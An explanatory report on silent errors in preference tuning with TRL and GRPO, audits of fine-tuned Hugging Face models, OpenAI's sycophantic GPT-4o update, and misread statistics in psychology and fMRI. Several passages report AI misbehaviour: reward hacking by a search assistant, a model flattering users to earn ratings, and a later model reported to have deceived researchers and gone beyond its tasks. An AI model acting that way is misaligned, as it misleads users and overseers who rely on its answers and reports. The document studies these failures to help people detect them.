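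In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises anyone who sees this pattern to look at each component of the reward separately and at what the model is doing. In an invented example of how this can happen, a search assistant earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for each search, up to four searches. A wrong answer after four searches earns 2 points, while a correct answer after one search earns 1.5. Training then favours searching over answering correctly, and the total reward rises. Verma recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness. If the program multiplies the total by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer in the example still earns 1.5 points and the wrong one earns 0.

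The software in such a run does exactly what its user asked, so inspecting the library would not help. The user has to measure accuracy on a large enough set of separate questions. Verma also had a ranking that changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4 with 500.

When the reward stays at zero, Verma first checks whether answers to the same prompt differ in reward, and whether the program correctly extracts the final answer from the text. A grader that fails only occasionally can be harder to notice, because the reward doesn't stay at zero. Suppose the model writes four correct answers, and the grader times out on the last one. If the engineer's code records the missing score as zero, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the first three answers an advantage of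 +0.58 each and the fourth −1.73, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

TRL lets a reward function return "None" when it has no score, and leaves that function out of the answer's total. This works well when several functions score each answer. With only one, there is nothing to add up, and an empty sum is normally zero, so an engineer should check what reward an unscored answer receives. Counting the function's failures separately from the zeros it gives would expose the problem.

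Verma devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins SFT. A mask has to remove padding as well as the user's prompt. Answers in a batch have different lengths, so the software pads the short ones with meaningless tokens. If the mask leaves the padding in, a 20-token answer padded to 200 gets only a tenth of its proper weight in an average over all 200 tokens, and the model also trains on 180 tokens of filler. In an agent's transcripts, the mask must also remove text that a tool returned, or the model learns to write search results itself. The engineer can check a mask in a few minutes by printing only the tokens it keeps in several examples.

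### When the hardware changes the loss

Some errors depend on how much memory the engineer's processor has. If a batch does not fit, the software processes it in smaller parts and adds up the gradients before updating the model. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Jiang and colleagues mention that several libraries implemented it incorrectly, which silently harmed the training of a great many models over several years.

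The mistake is easy to make when averaging. Suppose a batch is split into two parts, one with 10 answer tokens and the other with 90. Each token should have a weight of 1/100. If the program averages within each part and then averages the two results, each token in the short part has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long part has a weight of 1/180, one-ninth as much. An engineer can check for this by computing the gradient for one small batch, first whole and then in parts, and comparing the results.

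TRL still has a GRPO option, off by default, that averages the loss over the tokens in each device's part of the batch. Hugging Face warns that the results vary slightly with the size of that part. With one answer per device, the option becomes the per-answer averaging that Hugging Face advises against, which favours short answers among the good ones and long answers among the bad ones. So an engineer who uses this option and reduces the batch size on each device to save memory can also change what her model learns about length.

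Faster generation brings a similar problem. GRPO assumes that the model in training wrote the answers, but vLLM, which generates them, computes probabilities with slightly different arithmetic, so in effect a slightly different model wrote them. Hugging Face notes that this can destabilise training, and TRL corrects for it by default. TRL's manual page describes two different corrections as the default. One limits the weight of a token whose probability differs too much between the two programs, and the other discards the whole answer. The list of settings on the same page shows that TRL discards the answer. After any such speed-up, Verma first measures the KL divergence between the accelerated model's output and the output of the same model at normal precision.

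### Experts and shared code

All these records contain only errors that somebody found. The first user to encounter a crash notices it, but a silent error goes unnoticed until someone compares the code with a formula or questions a result. The true share of silent errors in the two libraries is therefore probably higher than 38%. Bajaj's collection has the same limitation. It classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems as silent, but it could not include failures that nobody noticed.

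We also cannot conclude from the records that ignorance of the theory caused the faults. The people who wrote TRL's whole-answer option and its KL correction knew what each was for, and the error arose from combining them. Verma understood GRPO well enough to write a book on it and still lost runs. Theory does help people recognise faults, since nobody could have identified the wrong ratio without knowing the right one. But the contributor who found the error also took the time to compare the two. Automatic fault detectors now try to make such comparisons for people who lack the time or the knowledge.

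An engineer who wrote her own training code instead of using a library would still make silent errors, though different ones, and no outsiders would be reading her code to find them. An error in a shared library can affect thousands of training runs. Fixing it helps everyone who installs the next version, but does not correct models that people have already trained. If the insurance engineer later reads about a fault in TRL, she can tell whether it affected her assistant only if she recorded the library version and all the settings, including the defaults she never changed.

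## What released models, interviews and a laboratory's failure show

The experiments and repair logs show how preference tuning can fail, but they mostly cover work by researchers and library maintainers. For ordinary practice, we have to rely on released models, interviews, and companies' accounts of their own mistakes. This evidence is thinner, and none of it comes from watching someone like the insurance engineer at work.

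### Millions of models, few records

Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, also runs the main public site for sharing models. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 2,929,425 models there on 31 May 2026. The site gained about 3,000 a day in 2025. Many of these are image or speech models, and others are compressed or barely changed copies of existing ones.

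Most of them are little used. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with at least 200 downloads made up fewer than half of the 1.88 million then on the site but accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. But they also describe a growing group of developers who fine-tune, compress and repackage large companies' models for other people. Someone who downloads a model may therefore be relying on tuning by a stranger.

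Publishers seldom say much about that tuning. For a study of licences, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models in August 2025. The metadata listed training datasets for only 7.1% of the models and the starting model for 29.6%. Without the starting model, an outsider cannot compare behaviour before and after tuning. Documentation was better among models with at least one "like" and their ancestors. Jewitt and colleagues could link about 26% of this group to a dataset, though some of those links came from an ancestor's record.

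Publishers also disclose more than the metadata show, because some describe their data only in the text of the model card, the page that introduces a model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started with 2,688 variants of four small models, discarded those whose cards had no words about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model read the rest. According to the language model, 1,060 of the remaining cards stated the training method, 362 stated the dataset, and 147 mentioned safety. Evaluation results are rare too. González and colleagues found them for 5.55% of 5,027 models meant for software engineering.

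None of these counts separates preference tuning from other kinds of training. They also leave out private models, and the insurance company would have no reason to publish its assistant.

### An audit of public variants

Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, then tested some of these models. Their main aim was to try a patch that restores refusals, but they first measured how the models behaved without it. They picked variants by hand from the better-documented cards to get a mixture of tasks and training methods, and they acknowledge that the sample is not random.

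Each model received four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not comply with, averaged over five test sets. The cyber score is the equivalent percentage for requests to help with hacking. The third score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model agreed to answer, and the fourth, a general score, measures accuracy on questions of knowledge and reasoning. Three language models judged every answer by majority vote.

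The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.8 for safety. Its eight relatives averaged 50.9, a loss of 4.9 points.

| Relative of the chat model | What its makers did | Safety points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Released it before instruction tuning | 17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | SFT and DPO, with a content-safety dataset | 14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Trained it to call software functions | 5.7 |
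| code-instruct | Trained it to write programs | 3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Trained it to assess cyber threats | 2.0 |
| Abliterated | Edited its weights to remove refusals | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Trained it to write calls to software | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Trained it to reason step by step | −6.2 |

Two of these models give no evidence about accidental damage. Llama-3.2-1B is the base model from which Meta made the chat version, so it had none of that version's safety training to lose. The makers of Abliterated removed its refusals on purpose. Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points. Vikhr-Instruct became safer, although its model card does not mention safety.

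Even 3.3 may be too high. Han and Takahashi also measured how much the weights in one layer of each model differ from the chat model's. The difference is 18.3% for the raw Llama-3.2-1B, exactly the same for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, and at most 3.8% for the other five. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct probably started from the raw model. If so, Aegis-SFT-DPO, the only one of the eight trained with DPO, ended about 3 points safer than it began. The four remaining models lost an average of about 0.6 points.

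Differences this small are weak evidence. In the experiments of Fraser and colleagues, changing only the random seed once moved a model's compliance rate by nine points. The judging is also uncertain. Han and Takahashi found that the three judges all agreed on only 22% of about 276,000 answers from patched models, and that the majority had marked some answers as harmful although they opened with an apology and a refusal. A good test should show a large drop after someone deliberately removes a model's refusals. Abliterated's loss was small, so either the removal had little effect or the test failed to measure most of it.

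The four variants of Qwen3-1.7B changed differently. On average they were 0.7 points safer than the original, but the share of harmless requests they answered fell by 20.1 points. The most extreme was a model trained to use software tools, which gained 18.5 points for safety and lost almost 30 for harmless requests. A company that tested only harmful prompts would have seen only the safety gain.

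Han and Takahashi also tested larger models, again including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe. Four variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 1.4 points safer than the original, and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 2.3 points less safe. General ability fell more consistently, by an average of 8.5 to 13.4 points in each of the four groups. Some of that drop may only reflect badly formatted answers. The smallest Llama chat model had a general score of 16.9 before further tuning, while guessing would earn about 25 on the four-choice questions that make up half the test.

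The audit cannot show what the people who made these models understood. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO may have misunderstood DPO and damaged a safe model, or they may have known about the loss of safety and accepted it for the sake of something else. Or, as the weights suggest, they may have started from a model without safety training and improved it. The published score would be the same in each case, and a model card does not record whether anyone read the model's answers before releasing it. The choice of well-documented cards makes it even harder to judge what the makers understood, because people who write down their methods may also be more careful than average.

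### How practitioners say they check

Interviews can reveal what a model card leaves out. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields such as health care, law and education. The interviewees were software engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and marketing staff. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

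Twelve of them began with what the field calls a "vibe check", trying out the system informally to see whether its answers felt right. Few could explain exactly what they looked for. One, who was building a writing assistant, had made the process more systematic. She ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters, marked each answer out of ten in a large spreadsheet, and asked herself whether it sounded like a real person. Her marks were still personal judgements, but she could compare one version with the next.

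Seventeen interviewees collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen used automated tests, but nobody reported running a full suite of standard benchmarks on a product. One described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their purposes. Several also distrusted thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down does not show which.

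The paper's title refers to a problem that comes after testing. Teams collected results but could not use them to improve their systems, because they could not tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model itself. Preference tuning adds more possible causes. If the insurance assistant starts giving evasive answers, the cause could be the preference pairs, the learning rate, the chat template or the version of TRL.

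Larger surveys found similar results. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Nahar and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to software. Those teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work, and only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their systems. A study by Zhou and colleagues from before ChatGPT found that 71% of its mostly academic respondents trusted manual inspection over automated scores. Some of the people interviewed for that study also confused a quality with the number meant to measure it, and named a metric when asked about their goals for quality.

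van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checking as a sensible response to unpredictable systems, and argue that researchers should help people do it more systematically instead of trying to replace it. The experiments on preference tuning give them some support, since the loss and the standard benchmarks often failed to identify the better model. But an informal check finds only what the checker thinks to try, and someone tuning an insurance assistant may never try a harmful request.

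These interviews are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. The 19 participants mostly used finished models over the internet without modifying them, apart from some experiments with fine-tuning small models. The researchers recruited them for variety, through professional networks and social media, so "twelve of nineteen" is not an estimate of how common vibe checks are. The interviews still suggest that many people who deploy language models have no established way of noticing when a model has got worse.

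### The missing survey

Searches of the research literature found no survey or test of how well people who run preference tuning understand it, such as one asking TRL's users what $\beta$ multiplies, whether the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, or what they look at before releasing a model. A company or an online forum may have run one without publishing it as research.

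The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the experiments nor the repair logs measure how well users understand the theory. We therefore cannot say how many engineers lack this understanding, or whether they produce worse models than engineers who have it and use the same defaults. A survey would answer the first question, but answering the second would also require testing the respondents' models.

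Online discussions are poor evidence of what users misunderstand about fine-tuning. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads from the pages of 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Training and fine-tuning came up in 67 of them, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning remains difficult even with adapters. But people post when something has visibly gone wrong, so the threads miss failures that users didn't notice. They also show what users ask about, which is not the same as what they misunderstand.

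### A failure among experts

Even the laboratories that developed these methods can get them wrong. OpenAI had worked with reward models for years, and Gao and colleagues did their experiments on overoptimisation there. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. Besides flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

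OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns to do. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

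An invented example shows how a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The preference switches when the ratings' weight passes about 36%, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

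The update then went through more checks than most companies could run. Results on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But this test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn good ones.

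The warning came from experienced staff at OpenAI, who try out each version before release in what the company also calls a vibe check. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concerns, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to weigh good test results against these vague concerns. It released the update because the users in the test had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

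The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The insurance engineer could do the same if she had kept her old model and somebody was reading what customers said about the new one.

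OpenAI wrote this account within a week and calls its explanation an early assessment. The account does not describe a run that left out only the new signal, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. The company also had an interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake, but its account of the decision is more credible because it goes against the company's own interest.

Expertise was not enough to prevent the failure. The people who designed the training knew that models can exploit a reward, and they checked the result in several ways, but none of the formal checks measured the fault that mattered. Expertise was still useful, since only experienced testers noticed anything before the release. However, they had no test to measure their impression and no authority to delay the release without one.

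Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception, even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

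## What surveys of researchers and audits of papers found in applied statistics

Psychologists have been testing one another's understanding of significance tests since the 1980s, but no such surveys exist for preference tuning. Other researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of published results. Together, these surveys and audits form a long record of what happens when people learn a technical method from textbooks and software without learning its theory.

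### One recipe from two rival theories

Modern significance testing comes from two theories whose inventors disagreed about what a test is for. The British statistician Ronald Fisher wanted a way to weigh evidence on questions about which researchers know very little. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) explains the procedure in Fisher's later writings. The researcher states one hypothesis to be "nullified", which need not be a hypothesis of no difference, and reports the exact p-value. She does not use a fixed cut-off or declare the hypothesis accepted or rejected.

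Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. The user of their method states two precise hypotheses and decides, before collecting data, how often she can tolerate each of the two errors. Gigerenzer gives the example of a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. The average diameter should be 8 mm, and an average of 10 mm would endanger patients. She accepts a 10% chance of stopping production unnecessarily, but only a 0.1% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If single plates vary with a standard deviation of 1 mm, she can meet both limits by measuring five plates a day and stopping when their average exceeds 8.6 mm. When she stops, she acts as if the machine were faulty, whether or not she believes it is.

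Psychology students heard little of the dispute between Fisher, who called Neyman's position "childish", and Neyman, who called some of Fisher's tests "worse than useless". Their best-selling statistics textbooks, mostly written by people who were not statisticians, usually blended the two theories into one procedure without naming the inventors. J. P. Guilford's 1942 textbook was probably the most widely read in the two decades after it appeared. The index of its 1965 edition lists about 100 authors, but neither Neyman nor Pearson.

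Publishers may also have wanted a single recipe. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) reports that Hays, a well-known textbook author, dropped his chapter on Bayesian statistics, which, unlike significance tests, calculates the probability that a hypothesis is true. Hays told Gigerenzer that his publisher had pressed him for a cookbook with no hint of alternative tools. One author's recollection is weak evidence about why other textbook authors wrote as they did, but the blended procedure spread fast. Few psychology articles used significance tests before 1940, and by the mid-1950s more than 80% of the articles in four leading journals did.

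### What each step leaves out

This blended procedure is called the null ritual. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes it in three steps, each of which removes a decision that the original theories left to the researcher.

| Step | Judgement it removes |
|---|---|
| State a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation, and specify no other | Which hypothesis is worth testing, and what the researcher's own theory predicts |
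| Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%, and then accept your own hypothesis | How to balance false alarms against missed effects in this particular case |
| Always follow this procedure | Whether the test's assumptions hold, and whether the problem needs this test at all |

Neyman and Pearson would have rejected the first step, because nobody can calculate statistical power without a second hypothesis. As for the second step, Fisher called 5% a "usual and convenient" standard in 1935, but by 1956 he wrote that no scientist uses the same level in all circumstances. All three opposed the third step.

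Gigerenzer chose the word "ritual" because the procedure has four features of a social rite: a special number (5%), repetition of the same action, fear of punishment by editors and thesis advisers for leaving it out, and wishful thinking about what it achieves. He and his colleagues describe a student whose two experimental groups had identical averages. The student thought it would be unscientific just to report this, so he ran a significance test, and the difference was not significant.

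The first three features could describe people who know the procedure is flawed but follow it for the sake of their careers. A later section discusses that explanation. Wishful thinking is easier to test, because researchers can ask people what they think a p-value means.

### What psychologists thought a p-value meant

In 1986, Oakes published the answers of 70 British academic psychologists, all with at least two years of research experience. They read about an experiment that compared a treatment group with a control group and gave a significant result (p = 0.01), then marked six statements about the result as true or false. All six were false, and the instructions had warned that several or none might be correct.

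In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss asked people at six German universities the same question. The students had all passed at least one course that covered significance tests. The table shows the percentage of each group who marked a statement as true.

| Statement, shortened | British academics (70) | German academics not teaching statistics (39) | German statistics teachers (30) | German students (44) |
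|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have disproved the null hypothesis | 1 | 15 | 10 | 34 |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 36 | 26 | 17 | 32 |
| You have proved your own hypothesis | 6 | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| You can deduce the probability that your own hypothesis is true | 66 | 33 | 33 | 59 |
| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong | 86 | 67 | 73 | 68 |
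| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 60 | 49 | 37 | 41 |
| At least one of the above | 97 | 90 | 80 | 100 |

A p-value is calculated assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Most respondents knew that a test proves nothing for certain, but many believed that it gives the probability of a hypothesis. Teaching statistics made little difference. Statistics teachers accepted an average of 1.9 false statements, compared with 2.0 for colleagues who didn't teach it and 2.5 for students.

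The wording of the question may partly explain the most common error. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, a researcher who fixes the level at 5% in advance knows how often she will reject a true null hypothesis. Gigerenzer's 2018 review shortens the fifth statement to say that this rate is known, which is correct under their theory. Some respondents may have read the full statement that way. If so, the figures for "at least one" error are too high, though the other rows still show widespread misunderstanding.

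The groups were also small, but Gigerenzer found a much larger survey of 4,713 junior doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology in the United States, 95% of those invited. When asked whether the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct, 46% wrongly said yes, 42% said no and the rest did not answer. Yet 71% rated their understanding of statistics as adequate or excellent, which means many of those who answered wrongly must have been unaware of their mistake.

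### Why a significant result may not repeat

The last statement in Oakes's list has the most serious practical consequences. Someone who believes that a p-value of 0.01 means 99% of repetitions would succeed has no reason to repeat the experiment. Gigerenzer calls this the replication delusion. In his 2018 review he combined studies of 839 academic psychologists and 991 students, and found it in 20% of those who taught statistics or methodology, 39% of the other academics and 66% of the students.

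An experiment with 50% power shows why the belief is false. If the effect is real, an exact repetition has a 50% chance of giving a significant result, however small the first p-value was. If there is no effect, the chance is 5%. Suppose researchers run 1,000 such experiments, and the effect is real in half of them. They can expect 250 significant results from the 500 experiments with a real effect and 25 from the 500 without one. If they repeat all 275, they can expect about 126 significant results, a success rate of 46%. Of the original 275 findings, 9% were false, although every one had a p-value below 0.05.

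The insurance engineer could make the same mistake. Her new model won 15 of 20 comparisons, with a p-value of about 0.02, so she might expect a 98% chance of passing the test again with new questions. If the model's true win rate is 60%, the chance is 13%.

Gigerenzer's combined percentages mix answers about p-values with answers about confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for a result. Of the 991 students, 947 were asked whether a 95% confidence interval from one experiment would contain the true average in 95% of repetitions. Most of them, 755, were first-year students who had not yet taken a course on the subject. Only 44 students answered the question about p-values, and 41% of them held the delusion. Among academics who did not teach statistics, the share who held it falls from 39% to about 35% if the answers about confidence intervals are left out.

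Some of the surveys had low response rates. A Spanish survey reached 4,066 academic psychologists, and 10.3% answered. In Italy and Chile, 7% answered, and the delusion was rarest there. Gigerenzer's guess, which is reasonable, is that people with better training were more likely to respond, which would make his percentages too low.

Professional statisticians also make mistakes with significance tests. McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians tend to read evidence as a yes or a no, depending on whether the p-value is below 0.05. Lecoutre, Lecoutre and Poitevineau (2003), in *Even statisticians are not immune to misinterpretations of Null hypothesis significance tests*, showed the results of a drug trial to psychologists and professional applied statisticians. According to Gigerenzer, a small but statistically significant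 effect impressed the psychologists more than the statisticians. So expertise seems to help, but it does not remove the habit of treating 0.05 as the line between a real effect and chance.

These surveys measured what people believed about an invented experiment. They did not examine the respondents' own papers, so they cannot show that the people who misread p-values did worse research.

### Experiments too small to find the effect

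Studies of statistical power come closer to an answer, because they measure a fault in published work that we would expect the null ritual to cause. The ritual's three steps don't include power, so following them doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether an experiment is large enough.

Gigerenzer's review collects many of these studies. In 1962, Jacob Cohen estimated the power of studies in a leading psychology journal. For medium-sized effects, the median was 46%, less than an even chance of detecting one. About 25 years later, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the successor journal and found that the median had fallen to 37%. Only 2 of 64 reports mentioned power. An analysis of 3,801 psychology and neuroscience articles from 2011 to 2014 found median power of 44% for medium effects and 12% for small ones.

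These figures depend on the effect size that the analysts assumed. Katherine Button and colleagues instead used the average effect that earlier studies of each topic had found. The median power was 21% across 730 neuroscience studies, and 8% across 461 studies that used a scanner to measure the structure or volume of the brain.

A small study that finds an effect will usually overestimate it. If the engineer's new model has a true win rate of 60%, every 20-question test that it passes will show 75% or more. She will either miss the improvement or report it as much larger than it is.

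Researchers may knowingly settle for a small sample because participants and scanner time cost money, so low power does not prove a lack of understanding. But in a survey of 214 researchers, 89% overestimated the power of the research designs they were shown. At least some small studies must therefore come from a mistaken belief about what a small sample can reveal. Teaching could in principle correct that belief, but it would do much less about two other faults that auditors found in published papers: misprinted numbers and errors in the software researchers used.

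### Numbers that do not match

A psychology article normally reports a test in a standard form, such as "*t*(37) = −4.93, *p* < .001". The first number is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, and the second is the test statistic. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from these two numbers without seeing the data.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, wrote a program called statcheck. It finds results reported in the standard form, recalculates each p-value and flags any that don't match the reported value, after allowing for rounding. They ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them.

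| Type of error | Share of p-values | Share of articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The reported p-value does not match the other numbers | 9.7% | 49.6% |
| The mismatch also moves the result across the 0.05 line | 1.4% | 12.9% |

Half of the articles contained an error, mainly because articles contain many tests. The median article had 11, so even a careful researcher had many chances to make a mistake. The more serious errors affected one article in eight, but those articles did not necessarily reach false conclusions. The program cannot identify which number was wrong or whether the result was central to the article. For example, the p-value may be correct if somebody typed the test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03.

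Statcheck also makes mistakes. In 49 articles that people had checked by hand, it found about two-thirds of the results and flagged 7.2% of them as inconsistent, whereas the human checkers had flagged 4.3%. Much of the gap came from p-values printed as ".000", which the program counts as errors because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. The two methods found similar rates of more serious errors, 1.0% and 0.9%.

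Errors were more common among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% of which were not significant when recalculated, than among those reported as non-significant, 0.97% of which turned out to be significant. Some researchers may round a p-value of 0.054 down on purpose, and in an earlier survey about a fifth of psychologists admitted to rounding down. Others may double-check only the results that disappoint them, or journals may be more likely to publish an article whose error makes the result look significant. Nuijten and colleagues could not separate these causes. The overall effect was modest, with 76.6% of p-values significant as reported and 74.4% significant when recalculated.

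Error rates were stable or falling over the 29 years, although the number of tests per article rose. Nuijten and colleagues did not test this trend for significance because they had every article they wanted to describe, with no wider population to draw conclusions about.

Understanding the theory does not prevent this kind of slip. Gigerenzer's 2018 review gives the share of Spanish developmental and educational psychologists with the replication delusion as 46% in one table and 64% in another; his total is consistent with 46%. Oakes's question, as Gigerenzer prints it, describes two groups of 20 people but gives 18 degrees of freedom instead of 38. Statcheck would have missed both errors, because neither produces a mismatched p-value. But its users need no knowledge of statistics to find the mismatches it can detect.

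### A threshold that came with the software

In brain imaging, many researchers relied on a calculation inside their software that did not fit their data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. If a researcher tested 40,000 voxels separately at the 5% level, about 2,000 would look active by chance. To address this, researchers often test clusters. The software keeps the voxels whose p-values are below a threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001, and then checks whether any group of adjoining voxels is larger than would be expected by chance.

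In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested three popular software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner. They ran 1.92 million analyses on random groups of these people, treating them as if they had been doing a task. Since nobody had done one, any significant cluster was a false alarm, and 5% of the analyses should have contained one. With a first threshold of 0.01, up to 60% did. The stricter threshold of 0.001 did much better.

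The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to 3 million analyses and traced most of the problem to one assumption. The packages calculated how large a cluster chance can produce on the assumption that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so random noise forms larger clusters than the packages calculated. A permutation test, which reshuffles the real data to show what chance produces, does not need this assumption, and it mostly kept the false positive rate to 5%.

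The first threshold had a large effect on the error rate, and many researchers seem to have left it at the default, which was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog of Thomas Nichols's research group, includes a count of the thresholds in 480 published studies.

| Package | Default threshold | Studies | Used 0.01 | Used 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 44 (65%) | 11 (16%) |
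| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 20 (7%) | 206 (69%) |

Laboratories that chose FSL may have differed from the others in their training or research questions. Still, the simplest reading is that about two-thirds of the researchers in each group used the software's default value. Those who used SPM got a much safer test, whether or not they knew why.

Some of the criticism went too far. The 2016 paper reported false-alarm rates of up to 70%. Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain the AFNI package, replied in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that this was the worst result from more than 3,000 combinations of settings. Most rates were between 15% and 40% with a threshold of 0.01, and between 5% and 15% with 0.001. Another reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, describes the failure at lenient thresholds as well known. If specialists did know, the warning had not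 reached the people who ran 44 of the 68 FSL studies.

AFNI also contained a programming error that went unnoticed for 15 years. One of its programs generates random noise to find out how large chance clusters can be. It mishandled the edges of the simulated volume, which made the size limits slightly too small. Eklund and his colleagues reported the error, and the maintainers corrected it in May 2015, labelling the change "minor" in their log. When they repeated the tests, they found that the error had added less than 2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.001 and roughly 3 to 5 points at 0.01. At 0.01, the wrong assumption about distance, which the code implemented correctly, had raised the false-alarm rate more than the bug had.

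The paper also overstated how many studies were affected, saying that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published. Nichols wrote that he regretted the figure. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that it changed the interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the cluster test with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the share at no less than 10% of 23,000 studies. Even these papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test.

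Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for testing thousands of voxels, almost four times as many as the bad threshold affected. No software package forced researchers to skip the correction, so fixing the cluster test would not help those papers.

Others used an improvised rule that counted any cluster of at least ten voxels as real if each voxel had a p-value below 0.001. Eklund and colleagues found that this produced false alarms in 50% to 90% of analyses with nearly every tool. Cox and colleagues traced the ten-voxel limit to a 2009 paper that had calculated it for a single dataset, with a looser p-value threshold and voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm. Many later researchers kept the limit of ten but used voxels of 2 × 2 × 2 mm, so their minimum cluster had the volume of only about 1.3 of the original voxels.

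### Genes that turned into dates

Spreadsheets caused a simpler error in genetics. When a researcher types or pastes gene names into Microsoft Excel, it changes SEPT2 to 2 September and MARCH1 to 1 March. Excel gives no warning, and a list may have thousands of rows.

Excel converts some gene names to dates or numbers, a problem researchers first described in 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the supplementary files of papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. The rate was still 13.8% in the journal that had published the 2004 warning. In some files the errors were in the first few rows, where anyone who opened the file could have seen them. Of the 987 affected files, 166 had no other information from which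 a reader could work out the original name.

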